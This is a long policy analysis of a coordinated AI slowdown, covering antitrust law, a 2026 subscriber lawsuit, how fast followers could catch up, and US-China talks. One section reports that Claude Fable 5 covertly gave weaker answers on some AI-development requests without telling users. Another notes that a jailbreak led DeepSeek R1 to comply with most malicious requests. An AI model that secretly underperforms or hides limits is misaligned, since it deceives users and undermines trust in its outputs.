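| Feature | How it helps the pause hold | What a plaintiff could prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each developer can count on the others' restraint | The rivals agreed, and on what terms |
| Notice of failed tests | Everyone knows when to stop | They communicated about unreleased products |
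| Verification | A cheat is likely to be caught | They monitored one another's output |
| Penalties | Cheating stops being profitable | They gave up the freedom to compete |

The overlap is no accident, since developers who want to slow down have to police one another just as a cartel does.

Antitrust law is a greater obstacle to a pause if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each is tempted to continue even if the others stop. Preventing that takes penalties, which require an agreement. In a stag hunt, each developer would pause if it were confident that the others would too. Developers could get much of that reassurance lawfully if each paused separately, explained its own reasons and let an evaluator publish what it found.

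### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after the leaders of four developers endorsed a slowdown, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying users nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result.

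Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public, including Amodei's essay, the other leaders' replies to it that day, and the July open letter, in which staff from several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged offence as a public agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if companies control safety through private agreements, so the suit does not depend on believing that AI is safe.

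The companies' most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything. The four leaders made no specific promises to one another, and endorsing an essay does not create a contract. OpenAI's product launches later that month are also hard to reconcile with an agreement to hold back.

They can also invoke the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. It protects companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would harm their competitors. The July letter and Amodei's essay both asked the US government for help. But the doctrine would not protect companies that privately imposed the restraint they were requesting while they waited for an answer.

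Noerr-Pennington immunity has limits even where safety is involved. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court refused them immunity, even though many states routinely adopted that code as law. In another case, the Justice Department's *United States' Statement of Interest* discusses Noerr-Pennington and urges courts to interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly.

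The Supreme Court is considering whether to hear a case between drug makers and health centres that could affect what plaintiffs can infer from industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. In April the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the Court to take the case. In its brief in *AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP v. Mosaic Health Inc* (2026), the Chamber argues that belonging to the same trade association, or hiring the same lobbyists, should not count as a sign of conspiracy.

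The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement cost them something. If 50 million people paid $20 a month, and a three-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5% less, they would lose $150 million. Tripled damages would be $450 million, about 0.03% of OpenAI's reported valuation. Damages on this scale would not deter a company from signing an agreement it strongly wanted, but an injunction or a criminal investigation might.

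No ruling had been publicly reported by early December. The public statements look too weak to prove an agreement. Private messages between the companies could provide enough evidence, if the case lasts long enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

### Whether developers need an exemption

In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption", but he was referring to work that would give people confidence in AI's safety and did not say that OpenAI could lawfully sign a mutual pause.

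Supporters of an exemption argue that legal doubt deters companies even from cooperation that a court would probably allow. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives as its best example the joint testing by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, and suggests they may have tested only public models because they feared regulators. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated the point to the antitrust agencies. The two companies may equally have wanted to protect their secrets. A stronger example comes from Just Security, an online law and policy journal, which reports that fear of antitrust law keeps American developers from working together against distillation by Chinese rivals. All of them lose from distillation and so have a clear commercial reason to cooperate, which makes lack of interest a less likely explanation for their inaction.

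Opponents suspect that the companies' request for an antitrust exemption is a trick. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse", although it also proposes a structure for safety talks. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as an attempt to create a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

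Most specialists who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that shut out competitors, as the steelmakers did in *Allied Tube*. Another argued that developers have already shown they do not put safety first, so regulation would be better than an agreement between them. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber published no count, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how many experts hold each view.

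A standstill that binds only the leading developers gives smaller ones time to catch up. Additional terms could entrench the leaders, for example by requiring every new model to pass a test that only a large company can afford, or by asking cloud providers not to serve anyone outside the agreement. The leaders could also use safety meetings to discuss prices. The broad exemption that Law360 describes could allow much of this. A waiver would allow little of it if it covered only a defined delay, let officials attend the meetings and expired after a few months.

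### Lawful routes to a joint pause

Companies that want to coordinate have options besides a general antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. The routes below differ in what they could cover and in who could still sue.

| Route | Could it cover a mutual pause? | Who could still sue | Position in late 2026 |
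|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | They could explain when the rule of reason applies | States, customers and the agencies themselves | Comments closed in April |
| Review letter | Yes, for one detailed proposal | States and customers | Companies can apply |
| Narrow safe harbour | Only if Congress includes delays | Anyone harmed by conduct outside it | Bill in committee |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly, if the president finds a threat to national defence | Anyone harmed by conduct outside it | The power exists |
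| Law requiring the pause | Yes | Nobody, for obeying it | Proposals only |

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and took comments from 23 February to 24 April 2026, according to a submission by the Mercatus Center (2026), a research group at George Mason University. Felstead reports that several commenters asked for protection for joint safety work. In November, experts in the Chamber's survey were still asking for guidance.

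A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department, which may reply with a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, but in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about public health projects during the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A business review letter would suit a 30-day delay in releasing models, because the parties could describe the delay exactly. But the letter would not bind a court or stop customers from suing.

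Congress has created narrower protections before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act ensures that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual losses. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead proposes amending it to cover restrictions with a proven link to reducing risk, under a transparent, time-limited process. Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law.

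The main bill in Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), follows the second model. Its sponsors are Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. According to a one-page summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), companies could share information and help each other with threats such as theft, distillation and the use of American models as weapons. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and bear the burden of proving that they qualified. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026).

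In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed an earlier version as an amendment to the House defence bill. It would have been more useful for a slowdown because it also covered rivals who coordinated delays to reduce security risks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. Latta and a Democratic colleague introduced the House version of the separate bill on 23 July, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026) lists it as being before the Judiciary Committee. Even if the bill passed, developers could not safely assume that it covered a standstill on training, because the summary describes the permitted conduct as sharing information and assistance.

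The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Using it to reduce output would be unusual, but officials could argue that a pause protects critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks. This would be the quickest way to protect a formal pause from antitrust claims because it needs no new law, but the president would have to want the pause.

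Informal encouragement from officials would not exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that even tacit approval gave no immunity. Developers therefore could not rely on the September accord with the White House to protect a side agreement to slow down.

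The most secure route is a law that requires each developer to stop under defined conditions. A company that obeys it has not conspired with anyone and does not need to negotiate with its rivals. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait would work this way if Congress adopted it. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI* that Congress, not the states, should act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. President Trump has shown little enthusiasm, saying in September that strongly implemented regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

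An American exemption would not protect developers from European Union law, which applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. Article 101 does exempt agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. EU rules also favour joint research between companies with complementary skills, as Felstead notes. Developers could argue that a pause for joint safety research qualifies, but they would have to show that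 it leaves enough competition between them.

### Release dates set by Washington

The US government has already influenced when models come out, without any agreement between their developers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

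These measures avoid the antitrust problem because each company deals separately with the government. A 30-day review could also serve some of the purpose of a joint release rule, since every developer would expect its rivals to go through the same process. But developers need to know that the process is the same for everyone, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer whose model waits 30 days cannot tell whether a competitor's waited ten, or whether officials favoured one company. The reviews would reassure rivals much more if the government published its criteria and dates.

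The withdrawal in June shows that the US government can take a model off the market within days. Imposing a standstill would require a different kind of order, because blocking a release does not stop research.

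## Developers outside the agreement: followers, new entrants and open models

While the parties to an agreement hold back, outsiders can catch up. If the first outsider to catch up is careless about safety, the agreement could give the lead to the developer its members least want to have it.

An agreement can also make it more profitable to compete with its members. Cartels that keep prices high attract new sellers, and a standstill would also weaken price competition. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. A standstill could make that premium last longer,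 and an outsider with a similar model could take a share of it.

Some customers were already looking for cheaper suppliers in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of the software company Kong as saying use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

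### Which companies would matter

Any one of the five US frontier developers could undo an agreement among the other four. Meta and xAI are the obvious concerns, since neither is publicly known to have paused training in 2026. xAI's parent, SpaceX, owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April, scored 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had almost exactly the same score.

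The foreign developers closest to the US frontier are the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that one widely used index ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the same article, Europe is not a contender because it has shown no meaningful interest in competing.

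### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Epoch AI uses its index for this, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own set of benchmarks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute for hacking ability alone, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another.

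| Follower | Measured by | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | Epoch AI, general index | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Best open-weight models | Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, several benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, preliminary index score | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
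| Best open-weight models, hacking only | UK AI Security Institute, in Semafor | August 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, hacking only | Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

One way to estimate a follower's lag is to project when it will reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projected that Moonshot or Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. The range for Z.ai's lag runs from under seven months to more than twelve.

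These figures probably understate the lead, because they compare only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Chinese developers also do less safety testing, so they may release a model sooner after finishing it.

The gap also depends on the skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and American government study, found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. Axios took K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, since Amodei had said ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind. But his estimate was about the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and K3's good results were on other kinds of test.

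The start date of a standstill would matter too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, widening when a leader finds a new method and narrowing as the others work out what it did. Leaders who stopped just after a breakthrough would have longer before others caught up than leaders who stopped six months later.

### What keeps newcomers out and what helps them

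The largest barrier is computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't fully keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls keep the gap wide, though Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance get around them by training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

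Chips are also expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. That is about 360 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI gives as $105 million. But developers can also raise money from investors, and Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

The leaders also pay more for staff. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. A standstill would give researchers who want to keep building a reason to leave, and they would take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and within five years it was competing with OpenAI for first place.

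A follower can also learn a good deal without hiring anyone. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months. They still had to do their own training runs and experiments, and experiments use most of a developer's computing power.

Distillation is probably the followers' best shortcut. When researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen models on the output of DeepSeek's R1, the version with 32 billion parameters got 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, compared with 72% for R1. The version with 1.5 billion parameters got only 34%. *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it. Distillation doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning either.

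Two models in Epoch AI's data show how large these advantages can be when combined. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on the index. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about one eleventh of the estimated training computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, which would explain a saving of only about 40% over six months. Much of the rest could come from copying and distillation, a focus on skills that benchmarks measure, or an error in the computation estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

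### Cheap to use, expensive to lead

Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye warn against treating these figures as exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year.

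Both estimates measure the cost of using a model that performs at a level AI has already reached. To lead, a company has to train a better model than anyone else's, and the cost of doing so keeps rising. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up can therefore use a model as good as last year's best for very little money and still have no prospect of training one that leads the field.

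Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are getting cheaper too. The cheap model in the example above, for instance, is OpenAI's. Falling prices protect the leaders only while they keep releasing cheaper models, which a ban on all training would prevent. The signatories would do better to allow training of smaller models that are no more capable than those already on sale. That would keep their prices falling and give outsiders less reason to enter.

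A standstill would also make it easier for other developers to catch up, because the leaders would stop advancing. If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps halving every eight months, a developer with a quarter of the leaders' computing power could match them in 16 months without copying anything. A developer with a tenth would need about 27 months.

### How long a lead lasts

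A simple model shows how fast outsiders would catch up. Suppose the leaders are L months ahead, measured in progress at their normal rate. Under an agreement they advance at rate r, where 1 is their normal rate, while followers advance at rate f. The gap shrinks by f − r each month, so the lead is gone after

L/(f − r) months.

If the leaders start six months ahead and work at half speed (r = 0.5) while the followers work at full speed (f = 1), the followers catch up after 12 months.

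Whether f = 1 is realistic depends on which leader the followers are compared with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Z.ai has been gaining 16.2 index points a year and Moonshot 13.8. OpenAI has been gaining 14.3, which makes f about 1, but Anthropic has been gaining 25, which makes f roughly 0.6.

Followers who copy the leaders would slow down when the leaders did. If half of their progress depends on copying, that half drops to the leaders' rate, and f becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The six-month lead then lasts 24 months. More generally, if followers would normally advance at rate 1 and a share c of their progress comes from copying, the lead lasts

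L/[(1 − c)(1 − r)] months.

The table applies this to a six-month lead. The last column shows how far behind their normal schedule the leaders would be when the followers caught up.

| Share of followers' progress from copying | Full standstill | Leaders at half speed | Leaders at three-quarter speed | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 12 months |
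| Four-fifths | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months | 30 months |

The delay gained is L/(1 − c), whatever speed the leaders choose. They get the same amount of extra time for safety work whether they use up their lead quickly in a standstill or slowly through pacing.

Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing could provide time for safety work without sacrificing the United States' lead. In December Mowshowitz agreed that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Their claim holds in the model for short delays. A 60-day wait that sets research back by 15 days would use up little of a six-month lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for would use up far more. If half of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders, one extra year would use up the whole six months. Two extra years would require either a 12-month lead or followers who got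 three-quarters of their progress from copying.

The share of followers' progress that comes from copying therefore matters as much as the size of the lead, and nobody has measured it well. *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, points out that people often say both that Chinese developers copy American models and that China would overtake the US if American developers slowed down. If the first claim is largely true, the second is much weaker, and slowing the American developers could slow everyone without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

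The formula also overstates how much followers' reliance on copying would help the leaders. Followers could keep learning from models the leaders had already released, so they would hardly slow down in the first few months. They would slow later, when little was left to copy. A developer that could only copy would never overtake the leaders, but it might almost catch up with them, whereas the formula implies that the gap would never shrink.

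The model simplifies in several other ways. It treats capability as a single number, though a follower could match the leaders at hacking while trailing in everything else. It leaves out unreleased AI systems, which lengthen the true lead. It assumes that a slowdown brings the followers no extra customers, investors or staff. Progress may also be unsteady, since AI that speeds up research would help whoever has the best AI system and the most chips to run it.

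If the leaders slow down because their current models are already dangerous, the important date is when an outsider reaches that level, rather than when followers catch up with the leaders. Reaching that level takes L/f months. With f = 0.75 and a six-month lead, that is eight months, long before the lead disappears.

### Whether a small agreement is enough

Defenders of a small agreement can reply that very few companies are able to reach the frontier. Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, which supports their view. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also considers it unlikely that Chinese developers will close much of the gap in the next two or three years.

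xAI shows what a rich newcomer can do. It started in 2023 and released Grok 4 in July 2025, after a training run that Epoch AI very tentatively puts at more than seven times the size of GPT-5's. Grok 4 scored 147 on the index, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. Huge spending thus brought xAI close to the front in a little over two years. A company that started from nothing when a one-year standstill began would probably arrive too late to spoil it.

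A company already close to the leaders could catch up without copying them. If Meta were two months behind and kept working at full speed outside the agreement while the leaders slowed to half speed, it would draw level in four months. The agreement can therefore be small, but it has to include every developer near the front.

Even a complete agreement among the leaders would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, though six to seven months behind the leaders in hacking, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Because the model is open-weight, users can also remove its safeguards. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

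### Restricting access and the dispute over Fable 5

The leaders could also try to slow the followers directly. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said Anthropic had barred customers in restricted regions such as China, as well as companies elsewhere controlled by owners from those regions. Despite the ban, in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to *2028*, Chinese developers get past such bans with thousands of fraudulent accounts. A leader can completely prevent distillation of its best model only by keeping the model to itself or limiting it to a few trusted customers, which would lose it revenue.

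Anthropic tried a narrower restriction when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It disclosed in the model's 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development, such as how to build the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users would not know when this had happened. Anthropic openly redirected requests that triggered the model's limits on hacking and biology to a less capable model. It estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said that they avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms.

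Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype used to justify a monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, said concentrating these capabilities slows scientific progress and harms humanity overall.

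The next day Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but it did not remove them. Flagged requests would now go openly to the older Opus 4.8 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Anthropic said it kept the limits because its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with Claude, and because it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

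Making the limits visible addressed the complaint about deception but not the one about power. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do so. He proposed the reverse rule, under which everyone except the developer of the top-ranked model could use it to work on frontier AI. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance.

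Howard is right about the imbalance, but his rule would not stop the frontier from advancing for long. Followers would use the best available model to catch up, and one of them would then overtake the leader. Several developers would also end up very close together, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts they will take the fewest precautions. A standstill would work better with a rule that nobody, including its developer, could use the best model for capability research until the agreed period ended. Anthropic adopted this restriction for its own staff in November, but it lasts only 14 days.

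Limits like Fable 5's may not slow followers much. They cover direct help with AI development, but a follower can still train its own model on Fable 5's ordinary answers about code and mathematics. A follower can also use another company's model unless all the leaders impose the same limits, and a joint refusal to serve competitors would raise its own antitrust problems. Open-weight models weaken the limits further. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 appeared 37 days after Fable 5 and matched it on a test of writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Writing such code is one of the skills a developer needs to train large models.

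## Agreement between the United States and China

American developers cannot bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, but the US and Chinese governments together could bind almost every company near the frontier. Many opponents of a slowdown consider such a deal impossible and conclude that American companies must not slow down. They argue that China would not slow down, that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and that any slowing by American companies would give China that lead.

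### Would China keep going?

In January 2026 Amodei argued that if every company in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wrote that AI is too valuable to their economies and armies for them to stop developing it, and that nobody could enforce a promise to stop. Some Chinese developers' plans support his argument. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

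China would very likely keep developing frontier AI if the United States stopped alone, since it would gain ground by doing so, but it might accept a limit that also bound American companies. The Chinese government has the power to impose such a limit on its own developers. In 2020 it halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin, and it already requires developers to register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public.

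It is less clear whether China wants to limit AI development. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks of losing control that worry Anthropic's researchers. Beijing's safety framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own development, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). But China has little to lose by giving such warnings, because a country that is behind benefits when the leader becomes more careful. So although Beijing probably sees the danger, its warnings are weak evidence that it would restrain its own developers.

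### How dangerous would a Chinese lead be?

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that AI could replace the many people authoritarian governments have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. It also argues that a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks. If a Chinese developer had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, China could have used it to find flaws in American infrastructure before anyone fixed them.

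Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety test results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

The best objection to racing is that American developers could also lose control of their models, which would be just as harmful. The danger of a Chinese lead therefore has to be weighed against the danger of racing to prevent one. Suppose racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of a global catastrophe by 5 points. Racing is then worthwhile only if a Chinese lead would be at least a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Two people who accept those probabilities could still disagree about racing if one mainly fears dictatorship and the other mainly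 fears extinction.

Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings deserve to be taken seriously but should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

### How far could American companies slow down?

The third premise is most convincing when the race is close. Anthropic expects that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. If the American lead is only a few months, a long halt would use it up.

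Amodei accepts this but thinks that American companies can still slow down within the lead they have. A six-month lead would allow several 60-day waits but not the extra year or two he hopes for, so he needs China to slow down too, or to fall further behind. Coordination with authoritarian governments is the third step of Amodei's September plan, after embedded evaluators and coordination among democracies. He wants the United States and its allies to attempt it "to the extent this is possible".

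Even if all three premises are true, they rule out only a long halt by American companies alone, not a short wait or a limit that binds both countries.

### What the two governments said in late 2026

At first, each government treated calls for a slowdown as a trick to help the other country. Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that would benefit the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A slowdown that applied equally to both countries could not have given each an advantage over the other.

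Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes discussions of AI between Chinese and US officials during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington on 23–25 September. During the visit the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered these steps important.

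The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to jacquesthibs, Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

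These results are limited. China's account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work.

The Trump administration's policy on AI development is to stay ahead of China. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. In September, David Sacks challenged American developers to slow down without waiting for a law. When Amodei proposed such a law in November, Sacks dismissed the proposal as "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

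China's government talks more about controlling AI but has not offered to slow its development. On 3 November its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Strict standards could delay Chinese developers, depending on what the standards require and how officials enforce them.

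On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" might give AI goals that conflict with people's, and even threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that no Chinese outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about existential risk. As jacquesthibs points out, the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view and not a change of policy. Still, Chinese officials who want to raise the subject can now cite a Party journal.

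Some American analysts want to use the new dialogue to prepare for an agreement that neither government has yet decided to seek. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the two countries draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a similar strategy from the research organisation RAND. Under that strategy, the United States would fund technology now to verify possible agreements, because nobody knows which policy will turn out best.

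### Three possible agreements and the gains from cheating

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a ban on narrow dangerous uses of AI, followed by testing before release, and then a speed limit on self-improvement. The order largely matches how much a country would gain by cheating.

| Agreement | What a cheat would gain | How the other side might find out |
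|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Little from some weapons, more from faster decisions in battle | A defector, intelligence, or the weapon's use |
| Testing before release | Weeks of extra sales | Testing the model once it is public |
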